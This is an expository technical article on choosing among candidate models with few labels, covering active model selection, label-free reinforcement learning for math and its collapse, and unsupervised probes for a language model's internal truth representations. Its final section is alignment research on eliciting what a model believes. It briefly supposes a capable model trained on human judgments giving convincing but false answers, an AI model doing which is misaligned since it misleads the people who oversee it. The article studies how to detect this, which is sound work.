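Labels can correct a poor consensus. On Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset with images from several hospitals, the model chosen by consensus scored 11.3 points below the best, and 50 labels reduced the gap to 0.6. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gap fell from 14.8 points to zero. Labeling randomly chosen examples worked as well on Camelyon17, with a gap of 0.5 points, but left a gap of 3.2 points on RTE.

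The correction can also come late. In the transfer from sketches to clip art, CODA's first choice was 4.8 points below the best model, and the gap was the same after 50 labels, by which time Model Selector had found the best model. CODA's gap fell to 0.5 points after 100 labels. The delay may occur because CODA uses the consensus to predict each label. If most candidates make the same mistake on an example, CODA predicts that the label will agree with them and may be unlikely to request it.

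CODA's two worst results were on datasets where one class is much more common than the other. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, the best model was 98 percent accurate on the common class but only 54 percent on the rare one. CODA initially overestimated how common the rare class was, so it underrated this model. For example, if 90 percent of comments belong to the common class, the model's overall accuracy is 93.6 percent, which beats a rival that is 85 percent accurate on both classes. Estimating an even split would put the model's accuracy at 76 percent, below the rival's.

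On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, the model CODA chose was within 0.4 points of the best after 50 labels. Around the 70th label, CODA switched to a model that gives every sentence the same answer, and after 100 labels its choice was 56 points below the best. Looking at that model's predictions would have exposed the problem without any labels. CODA did well on some other imbalanced datasets, so imbalance alone doesn't explain these failures. Kay and colleagues attribute them to imbalance combined with biased models.

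### Why the winner's accuracy remains unknown

Labels that identify the better model may reveal little about how accurate it is. In the earlier example, models A and B disagreed on a tenth of the drawings, and A was right on 60 percent of those. Without labels for the other 90 percent of the drawings, A's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 6 to 96 percent.

Most active methods have a milder form of this problem. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Active Testing* that examples on which a model is uncertain tend to be harder than average, so labeling them makes the model's error look too high. The distortion is greater for overconfident models, so it can affect which model is chosen.

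The solution is to choose the examples at random, with known but unequal probabilities, and then correct for those probabilities. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived the weights for this. If the team labels $M$ examples from a pool of $N$, and $q_m$ is the probability of the $m$th choice at the time it was made, then that example's loss gets the weight

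$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

The average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the model's loss over the whole pool. When $M$ is much smaller than $N$, the weight is roughly $1/(Nq_m)$, so an example with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much.

Weighting works only if every remaining example has some chance of being selected. Model Selector and CODA always take the example with the highest score, so the weights can't fully correct the bias in the labels they collect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest occasionally choosing an example at random instead. Their proofs also assume that the model does not depend on the labels, so the weights don't remove the winner's curse when the same labels are used to select a model and measure its accuracy.

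Unbiased estimates can vary a lot when labels are few, so they are not necessarily the best basis for choosing a model. When Kay and colleagues chose models with these weighted estimates, the average gap on the 12 adaptation tasks after 100 labels was 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for CODA and Model Selector. To choose well and still get an unbiased estimate, a team can choose a model with actively selected labels and measure its performance on a separate random sample.

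### Training candidates to disagree

Active selection depends on candidate models disagreeing in useful ways, and the models in an ordinary pool may not. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of source photographs that always show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds would both classify all of these photographs correctly. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier to use, but ordinary training tends to produce only the one that relies on the simpler feature.

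Their method, DivDis, trains a single network with several output layers, or heads, that share the rest of the network. It minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{cls}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The first term makes every head $f_i$ fit the source labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabeled target data, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. The loss uses mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because one head could reverse all of the other's target predictions while relying on the same feature. The third term keeps the proportions of classes each head predicts close to expected proportions, so that no head predicts the same class for every input.

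DivDis then labels the target examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In a test with pictures that combined a digit with a car or truck, a single label chosen this way was enough to pick the better head, while labeling randomly chosen examples took about 32.

The main test of DivDis used pictures of birds on different backgrounds. In the source data, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, but the unlabeled target data included the other combinations. The reported accuracy is for the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst. Ordinary training reached 7.0 percent and DivDis 82.4 percent. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8 percent, or 36.0 percent with the same selection step as DivDis, so the labels were useful only because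 DivDis had produced a good candidate to select.

With four target labels, DivDis also beat two methods that trained on 128, one by adding them to its training set and the other by using them to retrain the network's last layer. This is strong evidence for using labels to select a model rather than to train one, but neither method used the unlabeled target data, which DivDis needs to make its heads differ. The researchers had also removed every source example that broke the link between bird and background.

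DivDis did less well on the standard version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the misleading link is incomplete, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 percent. JTT, which gives more weight to examples that an initial model gets wrong, reached 81.1 percent when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy and 40.6 percent when chosen by average accuracy.

Choosing examples well cannot make up for a pool with no good candidate, as another experiment shows. Each input combined four pictures, any of which could predict the source label. Lee and colleagues trained four heads and, for each picture, measured the accuracy of the head that followed it best. This was 99.4 percent for the handwritten digits but only 53.4 percent for the CIFAR photographs, where guessing gives 50 percent and the upper bound was 68.7 percent. If the photographs had determined the correct label, no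 choice of examples to label could have selected a head with more than 53.4 percent accuracy.

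## Labeled selection in language-model prompting and label-free reinforcement learning

A language model's answers change with the wording of its instructions, called the prompt, so different prompts can provide a pool of candidates without any training. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains a few solved examples of the task. By 2021, researchers were reporting impressive results from a handful of examples, but many had chosen their prompts by testing them on a much larger labeled set.

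### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how well prompt selection works without the larger set. They used LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes statements about 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labeled examples. They tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters.

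They compared two ways of scoring a prompt $a$ on the five examples. Cross-validation shows the model four examples and measures the probability it gives to the correct answer for the fifth. Minimum description length has the model predict each example from only the ones before it:

$$\text{CV}(a) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\log p_a(y_k \mid x_k, \text{the other four}), \qquad \text{MDL}(a) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\log p_a(y_k \mid x_k, \text{examples } 1,\dots,k-1)$$

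The researchers chose the prompt with the lowest score. Because the order of the examples affects the answers, they averaged each score over all 120 possible orders.

Both methods did only slightly better than choosing at random. The prompts they chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts found with held-out labels. For most model sizes, cross-validation chose a better-than-average prompt only about 56 percent of the time. With the largest model, it chose the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random guess, and some of its choices were far worse than average.

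The winner's curse may account for part of the 5 to 7 points if the researchers picked the best prompt on the same 120 test examples they used to score it. But it can't explain why cross-validation so often chose a prompt that was worse than average.

The problem also affected methods that update the model's parameters. ADAPET, a leading few-shot method at the time, had used validation labels to choose its prompt, stopping time and other settings. Its performance fell by 2 to 10 percent across eight tasks when Perez and colleagues chose hyperparameters using only the few given examples. They argue that anyone who tunes on a large labeled set should compare the result with a supervised model trained on the same total number of labels.

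### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Hidden labels also matter in newer training methods that don't use correct answers to assign rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those that end in the known answer, and training makes similar solutions more likely. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the known answer with the model's most common answer. If five of eight solutions end in 42, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. Other methods reward confidence, for example by favoring solutions in which the model gave a high probability to each word it wrote.

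He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority reward does to a single problem. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability $p$, and training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty changes $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

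which multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, and the model gives a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 30 percent, three updates raise the wrong answer to 84 percent and reduce the right one to 8 percent.

Real training takes smaller steps, and most of the experiments left out the penalty, but the experiments showed the same tendency. On four problems that He and colleagues tracked, the majority answer's share rose from between 11 and 22 percent after five steps to more than 98 percent after 50. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on only one.

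Training on agreement makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more truthful. It can still raise accuracy a lot. For example, a model that gets a problem right 60 percent of the time, with its errors scattered over many answers, can learn to get it right almost every time.

### How accuracy rises and then collapses

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on contest problems. Early in training, the majority reward worked at least as well as a reward based on the true answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem became more consistent while its accuracy fell.

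They varied four hyperparameters for five kinds of self-made reward, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The majority reward led to collapse within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem, but the model remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

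Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *When Self-Belief Misleads* whether wrong majority answers cause training to collapse. In their runs, the majority answers became less accurate before the model's test accuracy dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when they used the true answers to remove problems whose majority answer was wrong. This is good evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse, but the remedy needs the labels that the method was supposed to avoid.

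Training on wrong answers does less harm when there are few problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps of training on 32 or 128 problems, but training on 512 or more did collapse. In one test, almost all the majority answers to 32 problems were wrong, yet accuracy on the contest problems still improved. The model can't have improved by learning the right answers to the 32 problems, and He and colleagues think it improved by giving its most common answer more often on other problems, where that answer was already right.

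An even simpler reward also works. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested a reward that depends only on the length of the solution:

$$R = -\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the solution and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length allowed, both in tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows average accuracy over six math benchmarks. The entropy reward penalizes uncertainty and length.

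| Model | Untrained | Length reward | Entropy reward | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 63.1 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | collapsed | collapsed | 26.4 |

Much of the gain on Qwen3-8B probably came from finishing solutions within the token limit. The researchers capped solutions at about 4,000 tokens and suspect that the length reward helped by keeping the model from reaching the cap. Their other results support this. Without any training, doubling the cap raised the average chance that at least one of five attempts was right from 53.4 to 67.5 percent. Training with the length reward under the original cap raised it to 71.5 percent, only 4 points higher than doubling the cap did.

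### Stopping at the best checkpoint

The label-free scores in the table also depend on labels, which Zhang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and whether to use the trained model at all. All the label-free runs eventually collapsed, so they stopped each one at its peak validation accuracy. If accuracy fell from the start, they counted the run as collapsed and treated the untrained model as the best result.

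The rule needs the correct answer to every validation problem. The validation set appears to be AIME24, 30 contest problems that also serve as one of the six test benchmarks. The researchers tracked the model on the validation set every five steps. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps, about as long as the most stable one in the study by He and colleagues, would have 200 checkpoints. Choosing one takes at most 7.6 bits of information, but the choice can be between a model that has improved by 20 points and one that no longer works.

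Thirty labels are probably enough to rule out a collapsed checkpoint but too few to separate two that differ by 2 points, so the measured peak will often be a few steps away from the true one. The resulting loss is small when accuracy changes slowly. On the DeepSeek model, accuracy rose only briefly before collapsing, and the stopped models gained just 0.1 to 0.8 points.

If AIME24 was the validation set, the winner's curse somewhat inflates the AIME24 scores, but it should have little effect on the six-benchmark average because AIME24 makes up a small part of the test problems. On AIME26, whose problems came out after all the models, Qwen3-8B scored 36.7 percent when trained with the length reward and 36.2 percent when trained on true answers.

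Zhang and colleagues used a different stopping rule for the supervised runs, ending them when validation accuracy leveled off. The label-free leads of 0.5 and 1.7 points on the two Qwen models are small enough that this difference could matter. The supervised models also trained on the answers to about 17,000 problems, whereas a baseline trained on the validation labels would use only 30. These results therefore don't show whether 30 labels are more useful for stopping a label-free run or for training.

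### Warning signs that need no labels

The reward is useless for deciding when to stop because it keeps rising during the collapse. Entropy isn't much better, because it falls as the model becomes more decisive, whether accuracy is improving or getting worse. A fixed entropy threshold would not transfer well between models either, since He and colleagues found that models with higher initial entropy collapsed sooner.

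A team can notice some failures without labels because the model's text changes. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of a solution, the model's answers became too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average entropy, the model repeated itself. With the majority reward, the decline was more gradual and had no such obvious symptom. A model that converges on wrong answers can look just like one that converges on right answers, as in the two worlds with opposite labels.

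Zhang and colleagues looked for a pattern in how entropy changes during training. They sorted words into three groups by entropy, plotted the groups' average entropies in three dimensions, and measured the volume each run covered. Successful runs covered a compact region. One failed run had a volume of only 0.006, and another had 8.125. The volume helps describe the failures, but it isn't a stopping rule, because the researchers used validation accuracy to decide where each plotted run should end.

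The Model Collapse Step, introduced by He and colleagues, sounds more like a stopping signal than it is. It is the first step at which "reward accuracy" drops below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions for which the self-made reward matches the one that the true answer would give:

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[r_{\text{majority}}(y_{ij}) = r_{\text{true}}(y_{ij})\right]$$

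There are $M$ problems with $N$ solutions each. A value near zero means that on nearly every problem, nearly all of the model's solutions give the same wrong answer, and by then it is far too late to stop training.

The collapse step is instead meant for choosing a model to train later with true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from supervised reinforcement learning. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Finding it for all seven models took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training each on the true answers.

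The formula for this test includes $r_{\text{true}}$, although He and colleagues say that the test needs no true answers. Researchers need true answers to see when the model has collapsed, even though it trains without them. A small labeled sample would probably be enough, since the drop is so large.

A team with no labels could instead fix the number of steps in advance, but this would be risky because the seven models collapsed after anywhere from 14 to 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up the test. Training on 128 problems or fewer seems safer, but He and colleagues found that limit by testing one model with true answers, and another model may need a different one.

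### Why weak models fail

The majority answer is a poor training signal if the model rarely solves the problem. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares four sizes of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The confidence reward in the table, Intuitor, favors solutions in which the model's prediction of each word is far from a random guess.

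| Parameters | Untrained | Majority reward | Confidence reward | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

Early in training, the smallest model often had no correct solution to a problem among its attempts, so the majority answer had to be wrong. The model was still able to improve, since training on true answers helped. The jump from 3.8 to 53.6 percent in the second row probably doesn't come entirely from new mathematical ability. The model in that row already solved 55 percent of GSM8K's word problems before training, so it may have lost points on MATH-500 for how it presented its answers.

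Factors other than size also matter. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed immediately under every label-free reward, but a model of the same size that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning improved slightly.

Roy and colleagues reduced the problem by starting with easy questions, adding synthetic ones, and skipping any question on which no two solutions agreed. The smallest model then reached 32.8 percent on MATH-500, close to the 33.8 percent it reached when trained with true answers. Sorting questions by difficulty takes some outside knowledge, but it doesn't require the answers.

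*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward. The method spreads credit over all of a model's answers according to how often each occurs, and it penalizes every solution when even the most common answer has little support. It also gives less weight to problems on which the original model was inconsistent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 51.0 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2 for the plain majority reward and 51.4 for a reward based on true answers.

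The near tie with training on true answers depends on one science benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9 percent and training on true answers scored 73.7. On the four math benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1 percent, which is below the 49.0 from training on true answers but 6 points above the plain majority reward. RESTRAIN also has several extra hyperparameters, including the vote threshold and the penalty size, and tuning them on benchmark accuracy would require labels.

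### Buying labels during training

Labels can also correct the reward before a run collapses. Wang and colleagues let the training program request true answers for up to 20 percent of the problems it saw. It made two passes through 17,398 problems, so it could make nearly 7,000 requests.

Which answers it requests matters a great deal. For each problem, training compares the rewards of $G$ solutions by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

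$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A solution with a positive $A_g$ becomes more likely and one with a negative $A_g$ less likely. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change these numbers. With $A$ for the values from the true answer and $\tilde A$ for those from the majority answer, their score is

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A\rVert_2$$

Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, two are right, and one gives another wrong answer. The score is about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7, because the label reverses the training signal for seven of the eight solutions. If no solution is right, the score is 2.8, since the label only cancels a misleading reward. If the majority is right, the score is zero because the label doesn't change the training signal.

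Calculating the score $s$ requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts $s$ before buying a label. It trains two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE uses the most reliable majority answers as training labels. The second estimates $s$ for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels for those with the highest estimates. It skips the rest, which is more than half of the problems.

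The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3-Base.

| Parameters | Untrained | Majority answers only | 20% random labels, majority answers for the rest | CARE, 20% labels | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

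Labeling randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, because wrong majority answers to the other problems could still make the run collapse. Training only on the labeled problems worked better than combining them with majority answers, both for random selection and the other selection rules that Wang and colleagues compared with CARE. Majority answers were useful only after filtering. CARE's accuracy fell when the researchers removed the majority answers it had classified as reliable.

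This is close to a baseline that trains on the labels, but it compares two ways of training with thousands of labels. It doesn't test whether a small number of labels would be more useful for deciding when to stop training than for training itself.

The 20 percent budget also leaves out some labels. Wang and colleagues aim to maximize the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run, and identifying that checkpoint requires labeled problems. Majority-only runs collapse, yet their scores in the table are far above those of the untrained models, so the scores probably come from checkpoints near the peak. After comparing results on math tasks, the researchers also set the share of majority answers to trust at 10 percent for the smallest model and 25 percent for the other two. If the six benchmarks guided these choices, CARE also depended on the answers to their 1,304 problems.

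## Choosing among truth-like features in a language model

People can grade answers to contest problems because they know the correct ones, but they may not be able to grade a much more capable model's answers to questions such as whether an unfamiliar program is safe or whether a new drug will work. Training such a model on human judgments would reward convincing answers, including false ones. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore want to read the answers from the model's internal activity.

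### Narrowing the pool before choosing

The proposal has two stages. The first stage searches without labels to collect the model's truth-like features. For example, a truth-like feature that marks a statement as true also marks its negation as false. The second stage uses a few trusted labels or some further test to pick the feature that tracks what the model itself treats as true.

The list of truth-like features in a language model should be short, because the model learns features that help it predict text. Text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so representing truth helps the model predict the next words. Representing what a typical person would say also helps, but representing what one particular celebrity would say seldom does. In optimistic versions of this argument, the search leaves two to eight candidates, which take one to three bits to choose among, and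 even 1,024 candidates, or ten bits, would be manageable.

The last bits of information needed to pick the right feature might not have to come from labels. On questions far beyond human knowledge, a feature for what a person would say should stay near 50 percent, while a feature for what the model treats as true should often give probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. Because people are often confident and wrong, this test should use only questions on which people have no opinion.

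### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method for the first stage, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts that differ only in the final answer, "Yes" or "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes. They then subtract the average activations of all "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the answer word itself.

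A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gives each text a probability of being true. For activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ this is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" text of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for the "No" text, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\right)$$

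The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The first term is still necessary because a probe that gave every text a probability of 0 would have no loss under the second term alone.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' direct answers after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally frequent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS had evidently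 found something other than the model's output, though the researchers note that the drop may have occurred because the added text was unusual, not because its answers were wrong.

### The bit that consistency can't supply

Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$. If the two probabilities for a question add up to 1, as the loss encourages, the reversal swaps them. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is still 0.01. A perfectly consistent probe and its negation therefore have the same loss, so someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

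(When the probabilities don't add up to 1, the loss does distinguish the two, but for an irrelevant reason. It gives 0.65 to a pair of 0.1 and 0.1 and 1.45 to a pair of 0.9 and 0.9, simply because the second term prefers small numbers.)

If the probe is accurate, a few labels are enough to determine the missing bit. When the probe is right 90 percent of the time, like the cat-and-dog classifier, a majority vote over five randomly chosen labels picks the wrong sign less than 1 percent of the time. At the average CCS accuracy of 71 percent, five labels pick the wrong sign 15 percent of the time, and reducing that to roughly 1 percent takes about 25 labels.

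Burns and colleagues used far more than 25 labels. They calculated the accuracy of both orientations on each test set and reported the higher one, which uses all the test labels. This rule can't return a score below 50 percent, and random guessing on a typical test set of 400 examples would average about 52 percent under it. They also describe a way to choose the orientation without labels in principle, using conjunctions. The reasoning is presumably that "A and B" is true less often than A, so the right orientation is the one that marks most conjunctions as false. But a person would also call "A and B" true less often than A, so conjunctions can't separate human opinion from truth.

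### Two bits can need any number of labels

Suppose the search returns four candidates: the truth, what a person would say, and the negation of each. Choosing one of them takes two bits of information. A handful of labels provides the first bit by ruling out the negations. The second can take many more labels, because the only useful ones are for questions where what a person would say differs from the truth.

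If they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions that someone can label, and the correct candidate never makes a mistake, one such question is enough. The number of random labels needed for a 95 percent chance of hitting one is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)} \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

Choosing between two features takes only one bit of information, but it can require many labels. A random sample of 29 labeled questions has a 95 percent chance of including one on which the features disagree if they disagree on 10 percent of all questions. The same chance requires 299 labels if they disagree on 1 percent and about 3,000 if they disagree on 0.1 percent. If they never disagree on a question that someone can label, no number of labels is enough.

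Running both candidates on unlabeled questions and labeling only those on which they disagree normally helps. But these two candidates disagree on questions that people get wrong or can't answer. If the labelers share the common mistake, their labels favor the wrong candidate, and collecting more of these labels makes choosing it more likely. Useful labels have to come from another source, perhaps specialists answering questions that most people get wrong, or events whose outcomes have since become known.

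There may also be many candidates. Suppose a model stores $m$ unrelated facts, each along its own axis, with $+1$ for a statement of the fact and $-1$ for its negation. Any probe that weights each axis by $+1$ or $-1$ gives opposite scores to every statement and its negation, so all $2^m$ such probes are perfectly consistent. Only one is correct on every fact, and finding it takes $m$ bits, or one label per fact.

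Real models are unlikely to store facts so separately, but they might store them in groups, such as claims about medicine or claims that one political party accepts. Twenty groups would give about a million consistent probes, and one label from each group would identify the correct one. If nobody can label any question in one of the groups, two probes remain that agree on every labeled question but give opposite answers to every question in that group.

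In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. The training data were plain statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

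Choosing among 32 layers takes five bits of information. A few labeled negated statements would distinguish layer 5 from a good middle layer, but no number of labeled plain statements would. People can easily label negated statements, but they have to think to include them in the validation set.

### When another feature wins

All this assumes that at least one of the candidate features tracks truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss gives no reason to expect this. Any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however arbitrary, gets zero loss when $p_i^+ = h(q_i)$ and $p_i^- = 1 - h(q_i)$, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish among the $2^N$ such rules for $N$ questions. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every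 rule or that training will find it. The rule that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations.

The researchers then made another feature stand out by adding either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of movie reviews. When they applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Two standard ways of finding structure in unlabeled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, also picked up the word. PCA, used here in place of the consistency loss, finds the direction along which the data vary most.

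In a more realistic version, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned her opinion. This is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems, because the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was a sensible guide to what text would come next.

A third experiment comes closest to the two-stage proposal. The task was to classify short articles by topic, and the prompt described Alice's general attitude but not her answer for each article. On articles about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her view and the rest learned the topic, even though they differed only in their random starting values. Ten restarts would almost certainly yield both kinds, and a researcher could then use a few labels to pick the right kind. But the labels would have to come from articles about companies, because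 both kinds of probe did fairly well on the other categories.

By contrast, if a probe had learned to detect whether "Banana" or "Shed" was added, labels could not help choose between the probe and its negation, because each is right half the time.

### Harder tests in 2026

Adding "Banana" to a review is artificial. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a real user might face and tried a wider range of methods. Some used no labels, including CCS, PCA and a prompting method that uses a model's own answers as solved examples. Others trained a probe on labels from an easy task, comparing the size of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder questions.

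The first challenge was a competing feature. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions. When the prompt included a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, and less than 2 with a change of tense. The drop in accuracy apparently depends on how prominent the competing feature is to the model.

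For LIAR, a collection of political statements, the question in the prompt was whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. For online comments, the question was whether each comment was sexually explicit, and every method except prompting gave answers that matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its sexual explicitness.

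The second challenge was imbalance, since someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the unlabeled training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons, which reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller. On the math problems, CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, not when all were wrong.

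The third challenge is relevant to choosing by confidence. It mixes equal numbers of math solutions and political value judgments, which have no correct answer, and checks whether the scores for the value judgments stay in the middle. The measure is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the spread of the math scores. The share is 50 percent if a method is equally confident about both and close to 100 percent if only the math scores vary. No method without labels for the task reached 60 percent, and CCS mostly separated the math solutions from the value judgments. These results suggest that confidence is a poor way to tell the candidates apart, although the challenge doesn't test questions on which people have no opinion but the model has an answer.

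Two of the tested remedies resemble the two-stage proposal. Both use the first 128 or 256 PCA directions as a pool. One weights each direction by its AUROC on the easy labeled task, and the other weights them by agreement, without labels. On the political statements, these PCA ensembles were the only methods whose answers matched factual correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. Since the version without labels also achieved this with the same pool, the easy labels can't fully explain the result. Neither remedy was reliable on the other tests.

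The label-based version also selects very softly, because it makes each weight proportional to $e^{\text{AUROC}/0.1}$. If one of 128 directions had an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest were no better than chance at 0.5, the good one would get only 30 percent of the weight. A direction at 0.1 would get almost none, even though reversing its sign would make it as good as the one at 0.9. A sharper choice among the same directions and their negations might do better or worse.

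Before the search, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar contrast pairs and normalizes each group separately to keep features such as Alice's opinion from standing out. Canavan and colleagues found that this did not appreciably improve results in the test with the professor.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with a search over labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), tries to find labels $y_i$ for a dataset $D$ such that the model can predict each one from all the others. It scores a full set of labels by

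$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both marked true. The search starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly relabels an example, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves, or occasionally even if it doesn't. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

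| Accuracy | ICM | Trained on given labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Better of two replies (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender from blog posts | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

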